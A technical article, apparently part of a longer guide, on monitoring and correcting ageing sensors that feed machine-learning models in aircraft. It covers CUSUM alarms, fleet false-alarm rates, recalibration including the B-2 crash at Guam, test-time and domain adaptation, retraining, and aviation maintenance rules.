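On the ground, an airline can add up deviations that are too small to matter individually. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of a process with a target of 50 whose average rises from the eighth sample onwards. The running total of deviations stays near zero for the first seven samples and reaches 70 by the fifteenth, although the fifteenth sample is only 6 above the target.

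The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, turns this total into an alarm:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + deviation/σ − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

The deviation is the latest reading minus a fixed baseline, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Subtracting the allowance k each time tends to bring S back to zero when the deviation is only noise. This version detects upward drift, and a second copy with the sign of the deviation reversed detects downward drift.

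Suppose an altimeter's error grows by 10 feet a year and an external measurement checks it once a month. For illustration, let σ = 25 feet, k = 0.25 and h = 8. Without noise, S develops as follows:

| Month | Error | Added to S that month | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 ft | nothing | 0 |
| 12 | 10 ft | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 15 ft | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 20 ft | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| 29 | 24 ft | 0.72 | 8.1 (alarm) |

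The alarm comes after about 30 months, when the error is about 25 feet, or one standard deviation of the noise. With a fixed limit of three standard deviations, or 75 feet, the alarm would take 7.5 years.

Noise reduces the CUSUM's advantage. A single unusually high reading can trigger the fixed limit, and by the fourth year the drift has made such readings much more likely, so the first alarm typically comes after about three and a half years. Noise also brings the CUSUM alarm forward, to a little over two years. The comparison is fair because both rules give a false alarm about once in 370 readings if the noise is independent from month to month. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides software that calculates such figures for both steady drift and sudden changes in the average.

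The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of rule. Some monitoring programs compare each reading with the average from a year earlier, so that the baseline keeps up with normal changes. If a sensor drifts by 10 feet a year, the difference is always 10 feet, far below the 75-foot threshold. Apart from chance alarms, the test never detects the drift, however large the total error becomes. CUSUM does little better with that baseline, because 10 feet is only 0.4σ and S grows slowly. With a baseline that trailed by six months, the difference would be 5 feet, which is smaller than the allowance.

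A fixed baseline avoids this but has to be accurate. If it comes from 12 monthly readings, its standard error is 25/√12, or about 7 feet. That exceeds the allowance of 0.25 × 25, or about 6 feet, so a baseline 7 feet too low would make S tend to rise even for a stable altimeter. Taking more readings at the start would solve the problem, provided they came from a period short enough for drift to be negligible.

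Designers usually choose k and h by the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a change that matters. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, it is 465 readings without a change and about 10 after a sudden shift of 1σ, according to the statistics software maker SigmaXL. Those settings suit shifts that are larger and more sudden than the altimeter's drift but, ignoring noise, they would still detect that drift after 32 months.

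Starting S at h/2 instead of zero shortens the wait for an alarm after a 1σ shift from about 10 readings to 6, but slightly increases false alarms. This would be useful after mechanics replace a sensor, because an installation or calibration error is present from the first flight.

### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one sensor can produce many false alarms across a large fleet. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that a 3σ limit gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. An airline that takes one altimeter reading a month from each of 300 aircraft would therefore have about 10 false alarms a year. If it also checked ten quantities on each aircraft every day, it would have nearly 3,000 a year, or about eight a day.

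When real faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is good. Suppose three of the 300 altimeters start to drift each year and the CUSUM rule eventually catches all of them. With h = 8, about 10 of every 13 alarms are false. Raising h to 12 cuts the false alarms to about 1.3 a year, so most alarms are real. It also delays the alarm in the example from month 29 to month 34, during which the error grows by another 4 feet. This delay is usually worth accepting for slow drift, because a few months matter little and staff who investigate ten false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

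The jet-engine alarm that Dahiya and Gupta tested went off on 5.1% of healthy readings. An airline that applied it once per flight to both engines on 300 aircraft, each making 1,600 flights a year, would get about 49,000 false alarms a year. Such an alarm is useful only as an input to a rule that combines readings from many flights.

These calculations assume that false alarms are independent, but they tend to cluster. In the truck-engine tests, the system diagnosed a fault in 169 of 2,520 groups of healthy readings, and all 169 came from one of the seven ranges of engine speed that the researchers had left out of training. An airline that opened a new route could similarly receive many false alarms in one week. When twenty aircraft raise an alarm together, the cause is probably something they share, such as a change in the weather data, so engineers should check for a shared cause before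 opening the altimeters.

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement for a detector as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because a requirement for "a robust detector" cannot be tested. For drift, the requirement also needs to state the size of error to be detected and the time allowed for detecting it. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection (2025)* defines detection delay as the time between the true change and the alarm. This measure works for a sudden fault, but a slow drift may have begun on the day the sensor was installed, so the size of the error when the alarm goes off is more informative than the delay.

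### Comparing two periods

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of readings could plausibly come from the same distribution. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of readings below each value in the two sets and finds the largest gap. If exhaust temperature varies from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 10 °C and the thermocouple has drifted by 2 °C, the largest gap is about 0.08. With n flights in each set, the usual limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36√(2/n). This limit falls to 0.08 at around 580 flights, which an airliner makes in a little over four months.

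A test on the ground can detect small drifts, but it reacts just as readily to a warm summer or a new route. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by testing the difference between the measured temperature and the temperature a model predicts from the flight conditions, instead of the raw temperature.

Tests on groups of images generally detect a shift better than checks on single images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and used them on others. On one new collection, a network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Two-sample tests compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with the original data and generally found the shift more often as the groups grew. The Cramér–von Mises test found it consistently even with 16 images. Detectors that checked one image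 at a time, when set to catch 95% of the shifted images, also flagged 83 to 88% of the ordinary ones.

The single-image detectors needed 0.1 to 4 milliseconds per image, while a group test has to wait until enough images have been collected. That wait could matter on a drone in flight, but not for detecting damage that accumulates over years. The two photograph collections differ in places and seasons as well as cameras, so these detection rates do not apply directly to ageing.

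Sequential tests repeat the comparison as new data arrives while controlling the overall false-alarm rate. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics (2025)* applied three such tests to a metro train's air compressor, using the previous week as the baseline for each monitored working week. All three raised an alarm well before an air leak that the operator had logged, and none raised one in two weeks without a reported failure. Such a recent baseline suits a leak that develops within days, but it would hide slow drift, as the trailing average does.

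Detecting a change also does not identify its cause. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions (2026)* searched for changes in the three-year gas-sensor data described earlier, using only ethanol measurements and correcting for concentration. It found widespread long-term change but warned against treating the estimated dates as when the sensors aged.

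### Comparing one aircraft with its fleet

An airline can remove many outside influences by subtracting the fleet's average or median from each aircraft's result. If an error in the weather model makes every altimeter appear 20 feet high on a given day, the subtraction cancels that error, while the drift of an individual altimeter remains visible.

The subtraction also removes any drift that the whole fleet shares. If every altimeter drifts by 8 feet a year, each aircraft stays at zero relative to the others. A mixed fleet can also give misleading results. Suppose the altimeters on the older half of the fleet read 80 feet high and the rest are accurate. The average error is 40 feet, so the accurate altimeters appear to read 40 feet low. As the airline retires the older aircraft, the average falls towards zero, and the remaining old altimeters appear to drift upwards even if their error is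 constant.

An airline can detect drift shared across its fleet by comparing the fleet average with an external reference. With 100 aircraft and independent noise of 25 feet each, the noise in the monthly average is only 2.5 feet. A shared drift of 10 feet a year then crosses a 3σ limit of 7.5 feet in nine months, compared with 7.5 years for one aircraft. But pooling does not reduce errors that all the measurements share. The unexplained rise of 2 feet a year in the Australian height-monitoring data would cross the same limit in less than four years, even if every altimeter were perfect.

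### External references

Only an external reference can reveal drift that every sensor on the aircraft shares. Ground stations and position broadcasts provide one for altitude, but an airline may have to find its own for other sensors. An engine should be close to air temperature after standing overnight, so the airline can compare its thermocouple readings with the airport's weather report. Surveyed runway corners can also reveal a misaligned camera, if the aircraft's position and attitude come from a system that does not depend on the camera.

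The reference has to cover the conditions in which the error matters. The overnight check would reveal a thermocouple bias of 5 °C, but it would miss a scale-factor error of 0.5%. That error would be less than 0.1 °C at 15 °C, too small for any airport thermometer to confirm, but it would grow to 3 °C at 600 °C. Finding a scale-factor error this small requires a calibrated instrument on a hot engine, as in a test cell after an overhaul.

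### When a changed input does no harm

Detecting a changed input does not establish that the model has become less accurate, and unchanged inputs do not establish that it is still accurate:

| | Model still accurate | Model less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs look different** | The airline flies more often to hot airports that the training data covered | A thermocouple drifts and sets off unnecessary engine alerts |
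| **Inputs look the same** | Nothing relevant has changed | An altimeter drifts while the autopilot holds the recorded altitude steady |

*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages for AI on satellites that would also suit aircraft. The first, distribution shift, means only that the incoming data has changed. In the second, the model's behaviour has also become inconsistent, which calls its reliability into question. The third, degradation, is confirmed only by labels or other outside evidence that the model is doing its task worse. Engineers can take small, reversible precautions at the second stage, such as saving more data, before degradation is confirmed.

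An airline often gets labels, the correct answers for a model's predictions, late or never. For example, a prediction that an engine will fail in 2,000 flights cannot be checked for more than a year. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels (2025)* points out that ordinary shift tests raise false alarms when a shift is harmless, and proposes D3M, a method that provably resists doing so. D3M belongs to a line of research that uses disagreement between models as a warning sign. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new data, at least some of them must be wrong.

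Disagreement between models would be a good signal of drift for the earlier engine pair, which combined exhaust temperature and fuel flow differently, because two small drifts made their estimates differ widely. It would not reveal a single biased thermocouple whose readings stay within the usual range. All the models learned that 905 °C calls for an alert, so they would all give the same wrong answer.

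*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention (2025)* presents another approach, designed for gradual shifts. It matches each batch of unlabelled data to the previous batch and carries the original labels forward. Suppose all temperature readings rise by 10 °C over several years. The method would match an old reading of 895 °C, labelled "no alert", to a new reading of 905 °C and give it the same label. If the model then raised an alert at 905 °C, the method would count it as an error. That would be correct if the thermocouple had drifted, but wrong if the engines had really become 10 °C hotter.

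No calculation on the unlabelled readings alone can settle whether the sensor or the machine has changed. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions (2025)* describes measuring performance loss without labels as impossible unless one makes further assumptions. For an aged sensor, the key assumption is usually that either the sensor or the machine has stayed the same, which is what the airline needs to find out.

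### Checking performance with few labels

Some labels come from normal operations. After a landing, recorded satellite positions show where the runway was in every earlier camera image, so engineers can check a runway detector without labelling by hand. Position broadcasts from other aircraft can provide labels for a traffic detector, although they leave out gliders and birds. Workshops measure the wear of the engines they open, and a full discharge measures a battery's capacity.

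Such labels may not represent the whole fleet. If a model decides which engines go for inspection, the airline gets labels mainly for the engines the model flagged and rarely discovers the faults it missed. Geng and colleagues describe the same problem on satellites, where a faulty filter discards the images that would reveal its mistakes. Their system therefore keeps a stream of images chosen without the model. In a case study on disaster images, the full system delivered 14.3% more of the important images than a simpler rule-based one with the same transmission capacity.

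An airline could follow this example by inspecting a random sample of the engines that its model classifies as healthy. If 50 inspections find no faults, the share of engines classified as healthy that have a fault is probably below 6%, though it could still be 2 or 3%.

Smaller changes in accuracy take more labelled cases to detect. An airline needs about 150 to have an 80% chance of noticing that a model's error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 inspections a year, collecting them takes three years. The airline can usually detect a change with fewer cases if it measures the size of each error instead of counting right and wrong answers, because an estimate that is off by 100 cycles then counts for more than one that is off by 10.

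When labels are scarce, automatic estimates can supplement them. Suppose an automatic method estimates that a model's average error on 2,000 flights is 8 cycles. Workshop inspections for 40 of these flights show that the automatic method is 3 cycles too low on average, so the corrected estimate for all the flights is 11 cycles. If the 40 flights are a random sample and the automatic method is reasonably good, the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the 40 inspections alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts (2026)* uses such estimates to monitor a model over time. Its alarm is meant to go off only when the model's average loss rises too far above its original level, and the method limits the probability of a false alarm.

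The airline can also choose which cases to label. The monitoring method for gradual shifts selects the cases that add most to the uncertainty in its performance estimate. For a suspected thermocouple drift, the most useful engines to inspect are those reading just above the alert threshold, since a bias of 10 °C changes the decision only for engines within 10 °C of the threshold. The airline still needs a few random inspections, because an unexpected fault may appear far from the threshold.

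## Recalibrating the sensor, the input or the model

An airline that has found drift can replace the sensor, correct its readings in software, or give the model an estimate of the sensor's age or the engine's wear. Replacing the sensor changes the model least, since it brings the inputs back towards their original state. All three options count as recalibration as long as the model's weights stay the same. A model update instead changes the weights or internal statistics of a model already in service.

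### Replacing the sensor

Mechanics remove the old part, fit and test a new one, and record the date and both serial numbers. This needs no training data and, unlike a change to the model, also corrects the reading for the pilots and other systems.

A replacement sensor can introduce its own error, as the angle-of-attack sensor fitted to the Lion Air jet did. Replacing a sensor also won't correct an error with another cause, such as thick paint around a static port. The best check is to compare the sensor's readings with an external reference before and after the replacement. If single measurements of an altimeter's error have a standard deviation of 25 feet, averaging 25 independent measurements before the replacement and 25 after it gives the change in error to within about 14 feet. That is enough to confirm that an 80-foot error has gone, but not a 10-foot one.

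### Correcting the reading

Solving the measurement equation for the true value, and ignoring noise, gives the correction

x = (z − b)/(1 + s)

Two reference points are enough to find b and s. A technician exposes the sensor to two known values, x₁ and x₂, and notes the readings z₁ and z₂:

- 1 + s = (z₂ − z₁)/(x₂ − x₁)
- b = z₁ − (1 + s)x₁

Suppose a thermocouple reads 102.5 °C when the true temperature is 100 °C and 605 °C when it is 600 °C. Then the gain is 1 + s = 502.5/500 = 1.005, and the offset is b = 102.5 − 100.5 = 2 °C. If the thermocouple later reads 906.5 °C in flight, the corrected temperature is (906.5 − 2)/1.005 = 900 °C.

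The reference points should be far apart. If a technician uses 100 and 600 °C, and the reference thermometer shows 599 °C when the true temperature is 600 °C, the corrected value at 900 °C in flight will be 1.6 °C too low. With reference points at 100 and 150 °C, the same 1 °C mistake at the upper point would cause an error of 16 °C.

A third point tests whether a straight line is good enough. At 350 °C, the line predicts a reading of 353.75 °C. If the thermocouple reads 357 °C, its error is nonlinear, and the software needs a correction table rather than a slope and an offset. With more points, the technician can fit the line by least squares and hold one out as a check.

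The correction applies to one physical sensor, so it has to be removed when that sensor is replaced. If mechanics fit a perfectly accurate thermocouple and the old correction stays in the software, the model receives 893.5 °C when the true temperature is 900 °C, and it does not raise the alert it should raise at 900 °C.

Some sensors can be corrected in service using occasional reference measurements. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, describes a pressure sensor corrected this way without a separate calibration session, and a motion sensor whose own processor learns to compensate for temperature.

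An airline could do something similar with monthly measurements of an altimeter's error. Each month, the software moves its estimate of b a fraction g of the way towards the latest measurement. If the altimeter drifts by 10 feet a year and the measurement noise is 25 feet, then with g = 0.2 the estimate lags the drift by about 3 feet and has random errors of about 8 feet. With g = 0.05, the random errors fall to 4 feet, but the lag grows to 16 feet.

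### The B-2 at Guam

A correct calibration procedure can still produce a wrong correction if the sensor is in an unusual state at the time. On 23 February 2008, a $1.4 billion US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed on take-off from Guam after technicians calibrated its air-data sensors. The accident did not involve machine learning, but calibrating a sensor in such a state could corrupt the inputs of any model.

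Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reports that moisture had entered three of the B-2's 24 pressure sensors, so they disagreed with the other 21. During preflight checks, the crew saw a message calling for calibration, which Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash* compares to setting scales to zero before weighing something. Hague (2009), one of the maintainers on the deployment, recalls in *Don't let lessons learned become lessons lost* that the technician followed the written instructions and the diagnostics found nothing wrong.

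O'Connor and Lloyd (2009), in *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety presentation, give the sequence that followed:

1. The calibration adjusted the system to three moist sensors and 21 dry ones, and the message disappeared.
2. About an hour later, the crew switched on the probe heaters, as their checklist required. The heat dried the three sensors, but the corrections for moisture remained.
3. The altimeter now showed 136 feet more than the airfield's elevation. The crew had no sign beside the runway giving the elevation, so they did not notice.
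4. During the take-off run, a caution light came on for several seconds and went out. The indicated airspeed was 12 knots too high.
5. Just after lift-off, the flight computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up by 30 degrees. The aircraft stalled.

In the simplest version of this error, a moist sensor reads z = x + m, so the calibration stores b = m. Once the sensor dries, z = x, but the corrected reading is x − m, so the correction is now the only source of error.

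In 2006, maintenance crews had found that running the heaters before calibrating solved the problem. They passed this on by word of mouth but it never entered the written procedure, which NASA's *USAF B-2 Mishap* treats as the main lesson. Stars and Stripes reports that the head of the investigation said nobody had known the sensors to get wet before flight, which suggests that the technicians' knowledge had reached few people. According to O'Connor and Lloyd, people also regarded the calibration as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter, although the flight controls depended on the same data.

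Checking that the sensors agreed could not reveal the mistake, because the calibration had just made them agree. Repeating the check with the heaters on would have revealed it, and so would comparing the altimeter reading with the airfield's elevation. O'Connor and Lloyd recommend calibrating under conditions like those of actual use and verifying against external references.

### Correction without a reference

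Many sensors in service never measure anything whose true value is known. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the correction that makes new data as a whole resemble old data. It measures resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in the readings that would turn one set into the other. If every reading has risen by 10 °C, the distance is 10 °C.

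The method alternates between two tasks:

1. A neural network called the critic learns to score old data higher than corrected new data. A limit on how steeply its scores can change makes the gap between the two average scores a measure of the Wasserstein distance.
2. The software adjusts the correction to narrow that gap, and the critic then learns again.

Ali and colleagues tested this on a simulated calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles in many small cells. Radiation weakens each cell's signal by a different factor. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to s = −0.1 in the measurement equation. The method recovered the factors from 100,000 simulated particles with a typical error of 0.018, compared with 0.056 for dividing each cell's new average by its old average. The method did better because one particle deposits energy in many cells, and the critic could use the pattern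 across them.

The errors were largest for the most weakened cells. They also grew as the ageing varied more randomly from cell to cell, from 0.016 with no random variation to 0.047 at the highest level tested. Ali and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to ordinary calibration, but they have tested it only in simulation, where the particles were of the same kind before and after ageing, so any change in the data had to come from the detector.

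### When the change is real

Unlabelled readings alone do not show whether the sensor or the engine has changed, so a method that matches distributions removes both kinds of change. If engine wear raises the average exhaust temperature by 10 °C, the method subtracts the 10 °C and hides the wear from the model meant to detect it.

A new route can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an airline moves an aircraft from airports that average 15 °C to airports that average 27 °C. Matching the new inlet temperatures to the old ones subtracts 12 °C from each new reading. An exhaust temperature of 900 K on a 27 °C day should correct to 864 K at standard conditions, but with the altered inlet temperature it stays at 900 K, so a healthy engine appears 36 °C too hot.

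Sensor drift and engine wear can look so similar that researchers use one to simulate the other. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) treats the wear curves from C-MAPSS as instrument drift and adds up to three artificial recalibrations to each run, some deliberately imperfect. Researchers can use the resulting data to practise scheduling calibrations, but it contains no information about how real engine sensors drift.

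Matching is safer when the airline has good reason to think the true values have not changed. It could compare the 50 flights before a thermocouple replacement with the 50 after it, on similar routes, because the engine barely wears in that time. It could also match readings from parked aircraft after allowing for the weather. Even then, the only convincing check is an independent measurement, because the method is designed to make the corrected data match the old data closely, whether or not the correction is right.

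### A baseline for each aircraft

Two healthy engines of the same type can run several degrees apart, so many monitoring programs compare each engine with its own past. The airline averages the exhaust-temperature residual over an initial set of flights and subtracts that average from later residuals. If residuals from single flights have a standard deviation of 10 °C, a baseline from 100 flights has a standard error of 1 °C.

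The baseline combines the engine's normal offset with the sensor's initial bias. This is convenient until mechanics replace one and leave the other. Suppose a thermocouple read 4 °C high when the airline set the baseline and has since drifted up by another 5 °C, while wear has raised the true temperature by 20 °C. The residual is 25 °C. Mechanics then fit a thermocouple that reads 3 °C low. The table shows how much wear the data would indicate:

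| Treatment of the baseline | Apparent wear (true value 20 °C) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old baseline | 13 °C |
| Start again from zero | 0 °C |
| Shift it so that the new readings continue from the old ones | 25 °C |
| Replace the old sensor's initial bias with the new sensor's | 20 °C |

Only the last treatment is correct, and it requires calibration records for both sensors. Starting again from zero is appropriate when the airline installs a different engine, but after a sensor replacement it discards the engine's history of wear. The airline should therefore store the engine's offset separately from the sensor's and reset only the one for the part that has changed. If the records are missing, an engineer can at least record the date of the replacement and treat the size of the step as uncertain.

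A baseline cannot reveal an error that was there from the beginning. An engine that was already worn when monitoring began will look normal, so a new baseline needs an absolute check, such as a test-cell measurement.

### Giving the model an estimate of condition

A developer can also leave the reading uncorrected and add the sensor's age, or an estimate of the engine's health, to the model's inputs. The training data then has to include correctly labelled examples from both old and new hardware. The battery models described earlier, for example, take the number of charging cycles as an input.

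Knowing a part's age helps much only if similar parts age at similar rates. Suppose thermocouples drift upwards by an average of 2 °C a year, with a standard deviation of 1 °C a year between sensors. After five years, the typical error is 11 °C. A model that knows the age can subtract the expected 10 °C, leaving a typical error of 5 °C. If the standard deviation is 3 °C a year instead, knowing the age reduces the typical error only from 18 to 15 °C.

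The recorded age must return to zero when mechanics replace the part, or the model will subtract 10 °C from an accurate reading. Training data from parts up to eight years old also don't show how a fifteen-year-old part behaves. Developers can test how the model handles older parts by training it on the younger parts in a fleet and checking it on the oldest.

An estimate of engine health can be more specific than engine age, but it often comes from the same sensors as the model's other inputs. If a drifting thermocouple makes the health estimate too low, the model receives the same error twice, once in the temperature and again in the estimate that seems to confirm it. Borescope inspections and workshop measurements avoid this problem but are available far less often.

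### Adjusting the model's internal statistics

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without labels. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes its earliest form, which adjusts batch normalisation. Many neural networks normalise the values between their layers as well as their inputs, using a mean and standard deviation stored from training. The adaptation replaces these with figures from recent data. If a value averaged 4 in training with a standard deviation of 2, and drift has raised the average to 5, the stored figures normalise the new average to 0.5, while the updated mean returns it to 0.

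This is distribution matching inside the network, so it can erase wear or a new route in the same way. It can also hide a sensor fault. Suppose a model moves its stored mean 1% of the way toward the latest value after every flight, and a thermocouple begins to read 30 °C high. After 69 flights, or about 16 days for a busy airliner, the stored mean has shifted by half the error. After about seven weeks it has shifted by 27 °C, and the model's output looks normal again. When mechanics replace the thermocouple, the model treats the accurate readings as 27 °C too low.

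Later methods also change some of the weights, often to make the model's predictions more confident. That helps if most of the predictions are right. But if a biased thermocouple reads 905 °C when the engine is at 895 °C, and the model wrongly gives a 60% probability that an alert is needed, training it to be more confident might raise the probability to 90%.

Over long periods, such errors can reinforce one another until the model assigns nearly every input to a few classes, a failure called model collapse. The usual remedy is to restore the model's original weights at fixed intervals, but this also discards useful adaptation. Lim and colleagues instead reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, restoring the layers nearest the output first. On one difficult image benchmark, this concentration had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, and the method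 improved on the previous best result by 44%. Concentrated predictions may be a weaker sign of collapse for engines, because a correct model classifies nearly all of them as healthy.

Another common safeguard uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher supplies labels for the student and changes slowly by averaging in the student's weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that this works for sequences of ordinary length but does not stop errors from building up over long ones. Keeping the teacher fixed often prevented collapse but slowed adaptation in some cases.

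*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of images with six kinds of corruption and found no lasting decline, so collapse is not inevitable. One method improved from 74% to 76% when the same noise returned after 160 other batches. But an airliner that adapted once per flight would reach 256 updates in about two months and about 40,000 in 25 years. All three studies used artificially altered or standard image collections, so none tested an ageing sensor. Training a network on its own confident answers did not improve its accuracy on the gas-sensor data described earlier, where the ageing was real.

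An airline that uses adaptation on an aircraft should cap the total adjustment and record it. The record serves as a drift monitor, since an adjustment that grows steadily for a year suggests that a sensor or the engine has changed. Running the original model alongside the adapted one also lets engineers see when their outputs diverge.

### Domain adaptation on engines and runways

Domain adaptation retrains a model with labelled data from one setting, the source, and usually unlabelled data from another, the target. In a common version, one part of the network turns sensor readings into internal features, and a second part learns to identify the setting from those features. The first part learns to produce features that support correct predictions on source data but are indistinguishable between the two settings. Other versions directly reduce the difference between the two settings in the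 features' averages or covariances.

*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* compares eight such methods with a model that receives no adaptation. Errors are in flights, averaged over all the transfers between simulated data sets:

| | C-MAPSS (12 transfers) | N-CMAPSS (6 transfers) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 24.0 |
| Best method on C-MAPSS (CADA) | 21.9 | 19.9 |
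| Best method on N-CMAPSS (ConsDANN) | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Worst method on C-MAPSS (HoMM) | 41.0 | 20.0 |

The average gains are large, but adaptation sometimes made predictions worse. In one N-CMAPSS transfer, the unadapted model had an error of 9.4 flights, while all eight adapted models had errors of 9.9 to 12.2. The survey suggests that the two data sets were already similar, or that the methods had aligned noise in the target data with real patterns in the source. A sensor fault could mislead the methods in the same way. An airline without labels for its own engines would find it hard to tell whether a transfer had helped or harmed.

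Matching also goes wrong when the source and target data contain different proportions of worn engines. Airlines remove engines before they fail, so target data often comes mostly from healthy ones. If half the source data comes from worn engines, matching the overall distributions can give healthy target engines features that resemble those of worn ones. Some methods therefore match the healthy and deteriorating stages separately, which requires knowing or guessing each engine's stage. The survey also covers a method for handling missing or broken sensor channels, but describes sensor faults as under-explored.

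In camera systems, showing the model suitable examples can matter much more than the adaptation method. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained runway detectors at Airbus and tested them on 200 real night images. The score is average precision, with a maximum of 100:

| Training data | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real daytime images | 58.6 | 15.2 |
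| 10,000 synthetic images, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic images mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic images, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic night images nearly tripled the night score, and domain adaptation improved on the simple mixture by less than half a point. The experiment concerns the gap between simulated and real images rather than ageing, but it suggests that a developer worried about hazy windows should add images with realistic haze to the training set before considering a more elaborate method.

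### Retraining and forgetting

Retraining with correct labels can fix errors that matching cannot. If inspections show that engines reading 905 °C did not need an alert, the model can learn the new relation between readings and alerts. The developer collects labelled data from aged sensors, trains a new version, compares it with the old one on data not used to train either, and keeps the old version in case the new one has problems. A changed model may need approval before an airline can use it.

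The retrained model then works properly only with aged sensors. If it was retrained for thermocouples that read 10 °C high, it will raise its alert at a reading of 910 °C, when the true temperature is 900 °C. On an aircraft with a new thermocouple, it will miss engines running between 900 and 910 °C. If the fleet has both old and new thermocouples, no single threshold suits every aircraft, so correcting each sensor's reading is the better remedy.

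*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes options for updating a model that range from retraining on the full data set to using a recent window or updating continuously. Retraining on the full data set limits catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from old data when it is trained on new data. Using a recent window lets the model follow change more quickly but may leave out a season or a rare fault.

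A developer who uses only data from after a change also has to know when there is enough of it. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) presents a test for this, CALIPER, and evaluates it on data that includes car sensors and a simulated chemical plant. CALIPER starts when a detector reports drift, so it suits an abrupt change, such as a new type of sensor, better than a decade of slow ageing with no clear beginning.

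Continual learning aims to update a model repeatedly without forgetting. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from plain online updating, which has no mechanism for keeping old knowledge. The paper reports that few machine-learning systems for accelerators have reached long-term use, because the machines' data drifts. In one accelerator application, forgetting did no harm because the model only had to represent the machine's latest state. Forgetting could do harm on an aircraft, because a new sensor or an overhaul can return it to a condition that last appeared in the model's data years ago.

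The closest work to aircraft engines is on rotating machinery. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) gives each new operating setting its own classifier, so that learning one does not overwrite another, and replays a limited number of old examples during training. It also describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which a model retains outdated knowledge and becomes worse at learning.

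Replaying old examples during retraining can give the model contradictory labels if the sensor has changed. An old example may pair a reading of 905 °C with "alert" and a new one may pair the same reading with "no alert", each correct for the sensor that produced it. Unless the developer first corrects the readings or adds the sensor's condition as an input, the model can only learn a compromise between the two labels.

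The way developers divide data for testing can hide all these problems. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, used the three-year gas-sensor data to compare two ways of dividing it. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the periods, so a model trains on samples from the same months as its test samples. Their alternative trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect:

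| Model | Periods mixed | Trained on early data, tested on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Automated system | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The three models performed almost the same when the periods were mixed. The automated system searched for suitable models and settings, then combined eight models, most of them random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The next best model in the full comparison, a convolutional neural network, scored 0.60 on the later data.

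The system's advantage depends on later drift continuing the pattern of earlier drift, and Schaller and colleagues assume that this pattern is largely learnable. Replacing a sensor would break it. The system also made many errors on the later batches, even though it had correct labels for every training sample.

An airline can apply the same test to a retrained engine model by training it on flights up to a certain date and testing it on flights from the following years. It should also keep some aircraft out of the training data, because all flights by one aircraft share its sensors' errors, and a model can learn those errors as if they were properties of the engines.

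## What aviation rules require after a model enters service

An airline cannot put a retrained model on an aircraft until it meets the aviation authorities' requirements. Binding rules already cover aircraft and sensor maintenance. In the second half of 2026, EASA and the FAA were still developing requirements specific to machine learning, so an ageing sensor that feeds a model mostly fell under rules that predate such models.

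### How aircraft stay airworthy

The company that holds the design approval, usually the manufacturer, must supply maintenance instructions. Airlines base their maintenance programmes on these instructions, and approved workshops and mechanics do the work. In the EU, Regulation 1321/2014 governs this maintenance, and EASA's *NPA 2025-12(B)* (2025) proposes changes to the regulation.

Some sensors have fixed test intervals. US rules, for example, require a test of the altimeter and static-pressure system every 24 months on aircraft that fly under instrument flight rules in controlled airspace. Many other sensors have no calibration interval and stay in place until an inspection, a built-in test or a crew report reveals a fault.

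Holders of design approvals must also collect and investigate reports of failures, and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA cites EU rule 21.A.3A, which covers these reports, and rule 21.A.3B, which covers airworthiness directives, the binding orders EASA issues when it finds an unsafe condition. Any change to an approved design, including its software, needs its own approval.

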